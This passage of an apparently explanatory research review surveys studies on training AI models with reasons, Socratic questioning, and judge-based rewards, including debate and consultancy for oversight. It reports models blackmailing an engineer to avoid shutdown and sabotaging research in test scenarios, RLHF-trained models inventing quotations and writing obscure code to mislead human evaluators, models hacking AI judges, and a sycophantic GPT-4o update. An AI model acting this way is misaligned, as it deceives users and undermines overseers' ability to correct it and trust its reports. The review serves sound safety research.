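No principle appeared in these prompts, so the models weren't following one they had just read. But the classifier may have recognised the tone, since a poetic or sarcastic voice is easy to spot. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. In their example, five of the personas declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style. The second stage also added 12,000 training texts, and without a control that added the same amount of other in-character text, one can't tell how much the introspection itself contributed.

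### Approved actions, with and without the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic had to correct a more serious failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Other developers' models did the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this problem to compare training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour plus the reasons for it.

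The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and collected transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. For a second set, they added a system prompt that encouraged the model to consider its ethical obligations, then deleted that prompt before training. Both sets contained only approved actions, but the second had more explicit reasoning about values. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

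| Training examples | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, approved action (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, approved action with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

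Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. The models had their private reasoning switched off, so the reasons were in the visible answers. But the added system prompts also asked for behavior such as transparency and deference to human decisions, so the second set may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. In one published excerpt, the AI plans to document an unfair decision and object through the proper channels rather than just carry on with the job.

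The advice data provide a stronger test of generalisation. In these examples a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the evaluation the model itself has to act, using tools. Training on the advice data was about 28 times more efficient than training on dilemmas that resembled the evaluation. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment, so it had learned more than how to handle three scenarios.

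To produce the advice, Claude drafted a response, reviewed it next to the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, and rewrote it. Leaving out the review and rewrite accounts for the 19 per cent in the table. This is compatible with the 2022 finding that critiques made little difference to large models, because Bai and colleagues removed only the written critique and kept the revision, whereas Kutasov and colleagues removed both. Both results fit the view that the benefit comes from revising an answer against a principle, whether or not the model writes out its objections first.

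### The same examples with different reasons

A cleaner way to test the effect of reasons is to keep the examples of behaviour the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the chats were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

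The researchers then applied the method to an agent that handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm. The model learned first from documents about a written specification of how it should behave, then from short conversations that followed the specification. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent with Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. With enough such conversations, however, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without the documents.

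Although the situation was new to the models, the specification had already addressed self-preservation and explained why fear of termination can distort judgment. A model that had absorbed this advice would do well on the test even if it had learned little about ethics in general.

Another experiment compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour and what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 with the extra rules and 2 with the reasons. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0. A model that misuses its rules this way can recite them, so this is some of the most direct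 evidence that explanations help with more than recall.

### Knowing the principles before following them

In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits they wanted it to have. Early versions could list more of these traits when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

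Later versions did better after the researchers improved the documents and added example conversations. They used four tests that differed from the training data, and some applied sustained pressure. In one, another model had five turns to make Gemini violate a particular trait and could change its approach after each reply. Some violations, such as giving up a position when the user pushes back, barely show in a single turn. The example conversations improved results on all four tests, and the documents improved results on most.

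The model also learned unintended habits from the examples. Google DeepMind wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each example looked reasonable by itself. But so many of them contained a clarifying question that the model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were not just memorising, but larger sets of documents could also have improved recall and conduct separately. The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, the models still gave different answers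 to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports the main negative result. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose the right action, with their reasons for rejecting the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

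On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations the first two usually behaved about equally well, and on agent tasks there was no significant difference among the three. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The good examples did help on the blackmail test, which is also the test that produced Anthropic's figures of 65 and 19 per cent.

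Two differences might explain why the laboratories disagree. Anthropic's documents described Claude and its own constitution, while OpenAI's described invented AIs that the model had no particular reason to identify with. Li and colleagues also followed their documents with examples of the behaviour they wanted, which OpenAI's experiment deliberately left out. Training on documents about good reasons may have little effect unless the model is also trained on examples of acting on them.

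### Good conduct from rewards alone

Training without explanations can also generalise. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI with ordinary numerical rewards. They wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, and used them to score the model's answers in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

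The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, by 9.1 percentage points on average. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. A control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve scores on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven, so the gains depended on rewarding the traits.

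They also restricted the conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. It's hard to explain such broad transfer as recitation, and nobody had trained the model on explanations of why the traits matter. But reasons weren't entirely absent from the training, because the grader used written criteria and, for some traits, rewarded the model for being open about its reasoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't compare their rewards with training on explanations, and Kutasov and colleagues' comparison used imitation, which doesn't reward good actions.

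A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. On 16 tests built from real users' conversations, the trained model did better on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, against 1.5 per cent for the comparison model. Refusals don't account for the gains, since the trained model still led on 19 of 20 tests when counting only the prompts both models answered.

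The trained model's good conduct also held up better under pressure. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14 and the trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. When the researchers fine-tuned the trained model to give bad medical advice, its scores outside medicine dropped much less than those of a model that had the same fine-tuning but had never been through reinforcement learning. The resilience may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.

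## Does Socratic questioning work on AI agents?

Socratic questioning leaves a model to find its own error, whereas a critique points the error out. Questioning appeals to people who worry that models only learn to repeat what a supervisor tells them, because a model that finds its own error has had to do some of the reasoning. Models often improve after questions, but most of the evidence comes from students that question a teacher or models that question themselves. Very little comes from teachers questioning students.

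### Four procedures with the same name

Researchers use the word "Socratic" for four ways of dealing with a model's mistake. Suppose a model is asked how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. The correct answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624, but the model overlooks "twice" and answers 3 × 2 × 52 = 312.

| Procedure | How it could expose the mistake |
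| --- | --- |
| A teacher questions the student | The teacher asks how many letters James writes in one week. The student counts four and notices that its solution used two. |
| The student questions a teacher | The student asks whether each friend gets two letters a week. The teacher says yes. |
| A model questions itself | The model splits its solution into smaller questions, including how many pages James writes in a week, and answers each one again several times. It keeps getting 12, but its solution used 6. |
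| An examiner looks for contradictions | The examiner asks how many letters each friend gets in a year. The model answers 104, which makes 624 pages in all and contradicts 312. |

Only the teacher who questions a student fits the usual idea of Socratic teaching. *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) gives a model rules for this role. The model must ask one question at a time, build on the student's last reply, and follow a wrong reply with an easier question. It must never give the final answer or the full solution.

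When the student asks the questions, the teacher can reply with an ordinary explanation. Self-questioning is a form of self-critique and has no teacher. Cross-examination is closest to what Socrates does in many of Plato's dialogues, where he questions people until they contradict themselves. Philosophers call this *elenchus*. *SocREval* (2023), which uses Socratic prompts to make GPT-4 a better judge of reasoning, lists it among ten Socratic strategies, along with *maieutics*, or drawing out what someone already knows. Schaul's "Socratic learning" is broader than any of these because it covers every closed system that learns through language.

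### Training a student to ask

In *Socratic Students* (2025), Ambati, Niu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to ask better questions of a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B. The student could ask five questions about each problem, and it attempted the problem five times after every reply. The researchers measured how often at least one of the five answers was right.

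The training ranks questions by their results:

1. At each turn, the student or a stronger "peer" model writes several candidate questions.
2. The teacher answers each candidate separately.
3. The student tries to solve the original problem after each of these replies.
4. The student learns to imitate the question that led to the most correct answers, and preference tuning makes that question more likely than the others.

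A question can be rewarded for leading to a better attempt, without anyone judging whether it is clear or clever. Li and colleagues' ECHO trains critics the same way, by rewarding critiques that lead to better attempts.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Mistral-7B solved. Before asking any questions, it solved about 12 per cent of the mathematics problems and 10 per cent of the coding problems.

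| How the student asks | Mathematics, after 1 question | Mathematics, after 5 | Code, after 1 question | Code, after 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freely | 24.9 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 75.2 |
| After listing what it knows and what it still needs | 29.5 | 88.2 | 31.5 | 72.6 |
| The same, with teacher feedback on one attempt | 48.9 | 90.5 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| The same, trained on its own questions | 69.4 | 96.1 | 39.4 | 79.0 |
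| The same, trained on the peer's questions | 79.6 | 95.3 | 47.1 | 78.1 |

The paper's headline gains of 54.7 points in mathematics and 22.9 in code are the differences between the top and bottom rows after one question, so they include the effect of listing what is missing. The mathematics gain also includes the effect of the teacher's feedback on an attempt, but in code that feedback came later. Compared with the same set-up without training, the gains are 30.7 points in mathematics and 16.4 in code.

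By the fifth question, the lead over asking freely had shrunk to 5 points in mathematics and 3 in code. For Qwen, the lead was 1 point in mathematics and 9 in code. Training mostly made the students faster. A model judge found that the questions Qwen asked after training resembled those the untrained model asked one to three turns later.

Training barely improved how well Qwen did at mathematics before asking any questions. With teacher feedback on a first attempt, the untrained model solved about 32 per cent of the problems and the trained versions 33 to 35 per cent. Qwen had learned to get more from a teacher but still needed one. Ambati and colleagues also don't mention setting aside problems for testing, so the students may have done well partly because they had practised on the same problems.

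### How much did the teacher give away?

The researchers used only problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't. This suits a study of questions, because the teacher always has something to offer. But it also leaves the student a lot of room to improve, and it excludes cases where the teacher is wrong or where the student starts with a correct answer and might be talked out of it. The gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

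The teacher's instructions also allowed it to reveal a lot. In mathematics, it couldn't give the correct answer directly or confirm one the student proposed, but it could explain every step before the last. In code, it couldn't write code but could describe the necessary changes in words. Ambati and colleagues don't report measuring how much the replies revealed.

Models tend to reveal too much when they teach. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) analysed 10,512 questions from users of a school science platform and found that every model tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, used the key scientific terms in more than 96 per cent of its opening replies. Training a 7-billion-parameter tutor to ask questions reduced that share to 13.3 per cent in a test on 30 new questions.

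Ambati and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller teachers, which gives indirect evidence of how much the teacher contributes. In mathematics, Qwen-7B improved about as much with another copy of itself as the teacher as it did with a larger one. In code, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter teachers raised its success rate by about 30 and 40 points, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter teachers lowered it. The student evidently didn't need a stronger model's knowledge in mathematics, but in code the larger teachers' replies probably supplied a good part of the solution.

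If the student could do the mathematics, one likely cause of its initial failures is that the researchers asked for only the final answer, which left it no room to show its working. The conversation gave it that room, and some of its questions came at the end of partial solutions. In one transcript, about a bouquet of three dozen roses, the student works out that there are 36 roses and that half of them is 18, then asks how to calculate how many wilted. In the problem about James, it writes out 3 × 2 × 2 and asks whether this is the right approach.

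Ambati and colleagues suggest that reasoning in a conversation works better than reasoning alone. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no condition in which the student reasoned alone at similar length before answering. Like a retry baseline, such a condition would show how much the student gains from extra work without a teacher.

### Models that question themselves

In *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023), Xu, Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a question and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If its confidence was medium or low, ChatGPT wrote smaller questions, answered them the same way, turned the answers into hints and tried the original question again.

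In one test, ChatGPT had to explain why a heavy rock in free fall doesn't accelerate faster than a light one. When it reasoned step by step, it answered that gravity exerts the same force on both, which is false. With self-questioning, it first recalled the formula for gravitational force, which it hadn't used in the other answer. Since that force depends on mass, it rejected the idea of equal forces and correctly answered that the ratio of force to mass is the same for both rocks.

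Across four sets of problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, self-questioning scored an average of 50.7 per cent, compared with 45.1 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 46.0 for a vote among several attempts. But ChatGPT seldom generated questions because it was overconfident, so the method tends to miss errors in answers that the model gives with high confidence.

*SSR* (Socratic Self-Refine; Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for disagreement among a model's answers instead of asking the model how confident it is. The model breaks its finished solution into small questions and answers, then answers each question again several times. It finds the step where the new answers agree least with the original, takes the most common new answer to that step, and rewrites the solution to fit it. The most successful version also checks the overall plan first.

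In their illustration, the problem gives *x* + *y* = 13 and *xy* = 24 and asks how far the point (*x*, *y*) is from the origin. The model factorises *x*² − 13*x* + 24 as (*x* − 3)(*x* − 8), which is wrong because 3 and 8 add up to 11. When it tries again, it gets several different factorisations, and the disagreement exposes the faulty step, but all the new attempts shown are also wrong, so a vote among them couldn't correct it. The problem is easy to solve without factorising, since *x*² + *y*² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121 and the distance is 11, but asking the model to factorise again doesn't lead it to that method.

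The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three methods on AIME 2025 and on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. In Self-Refine, developed by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its answer as a whole.

| Model and test | Ordinary reasoning | Self-Refine | Socratic Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano, AIME 2025 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
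| GPT-5-mini, AIME 2025 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.2 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5, Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 26.6 | 29.6 |

GPT-5-mini's 25-point gain on AIME is large, but the method gives the model many more chances to answer. A majority vote among five ordinary answers reached 49.8 per cent, so repeated attempts alone might account for about half of the gain. Shi and colleagues also ran the model with low reasoning effort on AIME, and the Socratic questions may have made up for some of the reasoning lost to this setting.

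GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points over ordinary reasoning, or about 15 questions out of 915. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the three, gained nothing on AIME 2025. Self-questioning may help most when a model can do each step but sometimes gets one wrong. It has little to correct when the model rarely makes such mistakes, and it can't fix a step that the model gets wrong every time.

### Cross-examining a model about facts

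In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used questions to detect errors rather than to fix them. An examiner reads a model's claim, asks the model questions about it, and follows up for at most five rounds before deciding whether the claim is true. The examiner can be a copy of the same model with a different prompt. In one example, a model claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, but when the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answered Hymenaeus.

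The researchers had GPT-3 examine its own answers to four sets of factual questions. Asking "Are you sure?" exposed between 18 and 23 per cent of its false claims. Cross-examining it three times and taking the majority verdict caught between 71 and 78 per cent. Leaving out the follow-up questions lowered the second figure by about 6 or 7 percentage points. Specific questions were evidently much better at finding errors than "Are you sure?"

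About one in five of the claims the examiner rejected were true. A student that revised its work after every rejection would therefore risk replacing correct answers, as in the experiments on capitulation.

Cohen and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to make false claims deliberately. On three of the four question sets, the examiner caught these more often than the model's mistakes. On one set of trivia, it caught 98.5 per cent of the deliberate false claims and 72.1 per cent of the mistakes. Contradictions should be easier to find when the model has learned the correct answer, but some of the deliberate claims, such as one that put the Scottish village of Wanlockhead in the French Alps, may also have been cruder than the mistakes.

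The method works poorly when a model's false beliefs fit together. In one examination, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. The two claims are consistent because both are true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had usually given it other false information too. If developers rewarded models for passing cross-examination, they would be rewarding consistency, even when the answers were false.

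### Questions compared with explanations

Researchers have hardly tested whether a model learns more from a question than from an explanation of the same error. A direct test would give a student model the same diagnosis of its mistake, once as a question and once as a statement, with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of text. None of the experiments on self-questioning, cross-examination or asking a teacher makes this comparison.

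The method in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (2022) is fairly close to Socratic questioning. A large model writes worked solutions with a small question before each step, and a smaller model learns from them. Because the smaller model sees the answer to every question, this tests whether adding questions to an explanation helps, not whether questions can replace the explanation. In *Socratic Style Chain-of-Thoughts Help LLMs to be a Better Reasoner*, Pei, Liu and colleagues also use questioning to produce training data, by having several models question one another.

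Ambati and colleagues' coding results also suggest that an explicit statement can help where more questions don't. Qwen-7B's success rate levelled off at about 58 per cent after it had asked the teacher three questions. When the teacher also commented on one of its attempts, after the second question, the rate rose to about 68 per cent and stayed there. But the teacher had seen test results before commenting, so its comment also contained new information. With Mistral-7B, the average benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

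*Beyond Direct Answering* tests a tutor that questions a model, because a language model plays the child in its lessons. The tutor succeeds if the simulated child states the scientific concept before the tutor has used the key terms, and the best tutor scored 0.63 out of 1. A tutor that explains the concept can't do well on this measure, since explanations normally contain those terms. The model playing the child presumably knows some primary-school science already, so the questions may be drawing out knowledge rather than teaching it.

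A method with "Socratic" in its name may not ask any questions. *Socratic RL* (Wu, 2025) describes a teacher model that studies a student model's mistakes and writes general lessons, which later training builds into the student's weights. If the student works out (4 + 6) × 3 as 4 + 18, the lesson is to evaluate the part in brackets first, which is a statement rather than a question, much like the general advice in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The paper is a proposal with a research plan and no experiments. *LogicSAGE* reports an average accuracy of 92.36 per cent on five benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model, but its "Socratic Error Correction" uses feedback from a program that checks logic, so the score also reflects the checker's contribution.

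The evidence about people is better, but mixed. Asher, Cao and Carvalho's *Turning Errors into Successes* (November 2026) reported a preregistered experiment in which 400 adults learned to write equations for fencing problems. People with a Socratic AI tutor corrected 64 per cent of their errors during the lesson. On later questions about the skills they had practised, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations, a barely statistically significant difference. They did no better on the other questions, and their practice took nearly twice as long. In Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues' *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2027), 20 graduate students revised mathematics problems they had written. The problems improved more when an AI showed the students rewritten versions than when it asked guiding questions, but the researchers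 didn't measure learning. Neither result transfers easily to models. Asher and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to motivation and to the practice people get from correcting their own mistakes. A model doesn't need a tutor to keep it working, since a developer can instruct it to reason for longer. People also remember a lesson, while a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it on the conversation.

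### When to ask and when to tell

A question should work better than a statement when the student has the relevant knowledge but hasn't used it. For example, ChatGPT made a mistake about the falling rocks but could state the right formula when a question required it. To answer a question, the student has to check its own reasoning instead of copying a correction. Its answer may also be easier to train on because it is in the student's own words, like the repaired programs in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

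A neutral question also gives a student with a correct answer no reason to abandon it. "How many letters does James write in one week?" doesn't imply that the student's answer of 312 is wrong. This advantage could disappear in training if the teacher asks questions only after wrong answers, because the student can then learn that any question means it has made a mistake.

A question can't supply knowledge that the agent lacks. If the agent repairing the Django patch doesn't know that Python treats an empty list as false, the teacher can ask a more specific question, but one like "What about an empty list?" already contains most of the critique.

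Agents have one advantage here because they can look for the answer outside the conversation. An agent that doesn't know how Python treats an empty list can pass one to the function and see what happens, so the question only has to identify what to test.

A teacher often won't know whether the student lacks a piece of knowledge or has failed to use it, but the student's reply can help settle this. If the student correctly says that James writes four letters a week, it can probably fix its own solution. If it can't answer even a very simple question, the teacher should explain. Asher and colleagues' tutor followed a crude version of this rule by giving the equation after six unsuccessful replies.

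## Does training to convince a judge make a model more often right?

A teacher who criticises or questions a model must eventually judge whether to accept its answer. When no program can check the answer, that judgment is often the only source of reward, so training makes the model better at getting its answers accepted. The model can do this by reasoning soundly or by writing arguments that make errors harder for the teacher to notice.

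### What a fallible judge rewards

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts every right answer and rejects 70 per cent of the wrong ones, so it also accepts 12 wrong answers. The table shows two ways the model could then earn more reward.

| | Right answers | Errors the judge catches | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
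| At first | 60 | 70% | 72 | 83% |
| After learning to solve more problems | 80 | 70% | 86 | 93% |
| After learning to hide its errors | 60 | 35% | 86 | 70% |

A model gains as many accepted answers when the judge catches half as many of its wrong answers as when it solves 20 more problems. Training favours whichever is easier to learn, and a developer who sees only the number of accepted answers can't tell which has happened.

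Training favors persuasion most strongly on problems that the model can't solve. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group are wrong, the model learns nothing from an answer key. This judge would accept two or three of them, and training would then make the model more likely to write whatever set those apart from the rest, which can't be correctness because all eight were wrong.

The judge's detection rate of 70 per cent is also only an average. A judge might spot every slip in arithmetic but never check a quotation. As the model shifts from bad arithmetic to invented quotations, the same judge catches a smaller share of its errors.

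### People who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference tuning with a reward model. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

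For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers saw that people mostly checked code by trying a few simple inputs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The last two columns show how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

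| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions and tested the later programs slightly more thoroughly than the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models improved and misled people far less often.

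The trained reading model got better at inventing evidence. When asked about open-access journals, it made up quotations with precise figures for economic gains, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the evaluators devised. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its errors were easier to spot.

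### A failed replication

In December 2025, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributed much of this result to the experimental set-up. The reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not determine which answer was right. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Under these conditions, training could hardly improve the model's accuracy, though it could still make its answers more convincing.

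The critics reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, reward rose while accuracy slipped, and the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the original fall in accuracy as reward rose depended partly on the choice of model or prompt, as well as on the missing text.

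This replication covered one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source.

The human results still hold for these particular models, which persuaded people to accept more wrong answers. They show what can happen when the reward can't detect errors and the model lacks the means to answer correctly, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary preference tuning has this effect. The critics accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products trained on user feedback. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it extremely flattering. When one user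 said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

### Small models and AI judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, which makes the effect easier to measure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. A judge with fixed weights read each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and its confidence that the final answer was correct became the reward. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 61 per cent of new problems before this training.

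| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts at first | After 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% | 99% | 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% | 90% | 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% | 78% | 61% |
| Answer key | – | – | 65% |

After training, all three judges accepted more of the model's answers, but the model solved no more problems. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The same training with an answer key in place of a judge did raise accuracy, so the problem for this model was the judging. An even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, made no clear gain when trained with the key.

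Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. Wang also asked whether the judge's ability matters more than how far it lags behind the model it judges, but twelve combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two effects. Almost all the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the model, the case that most worries safety researchers.

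### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping such a judge by training models to expose each other's errors. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, a developer can ask an agent for its answer without running the debate.

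The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the Django example, an agent could claim that its patch works and cite a passing test. An opponent only needs to suggest calling the function with an empty list. The judge can run that line even if they could never have found the bug themselves.

Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the prime numbers among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. It must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves. These must add up to the total, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks out a false one. The debater then splits that half the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

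Irving and colleagues show how much a limited judge could settle if both debaters argued perfectly. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With debate, the same judge could handle PSPACE, which contains NP and also includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

Real debaters don't play perfectly. The opponent in the prime-counting game must know which half is false, and in a long argument it may not be able to find the faulty step. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge must also decide the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues treat their central claim as one to test for each kind of task. In their own experiment, agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's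 accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the debaters could reveal only true pixels, so they couldn't lie about the evidence.

### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

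*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges couldn't. A tool marked which quotations came from the text. Each question had two possible answers, and the consultant argued for the wrong one half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

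| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, without changing their weights, by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The extra persuasiveness helped right answers more than wrong ones in debate, but did the opposite in consultancy.

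Part of debate's advantage came from the judge being unable to see the story and needing someone to quote the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

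Consultancy is also a weak baseline if the judge is gullible. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher recalls an earlier AI judge that believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, such a judge can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore used a judge trained to be better calibrated. They also changed the debaters' weights by training them to win debates against copies of themselves. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. According to the talk, no other arrangement they tested produced a significant gain.

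These experiments show that judges choose better after hearing both sides, but not that the debaters became right more often. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so each learned to argue well for whichever answer it was given, even a wrong one.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Most developers would let a model defend the answer it believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this arrangement with five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and defended it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed. The weaker model could see the whole problem and judged whether the solution was correct.

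Adding a critic improved three of the five judges by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected right answers about as often as before. When training a model, reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer trains the model to treat a flawed solution as good.

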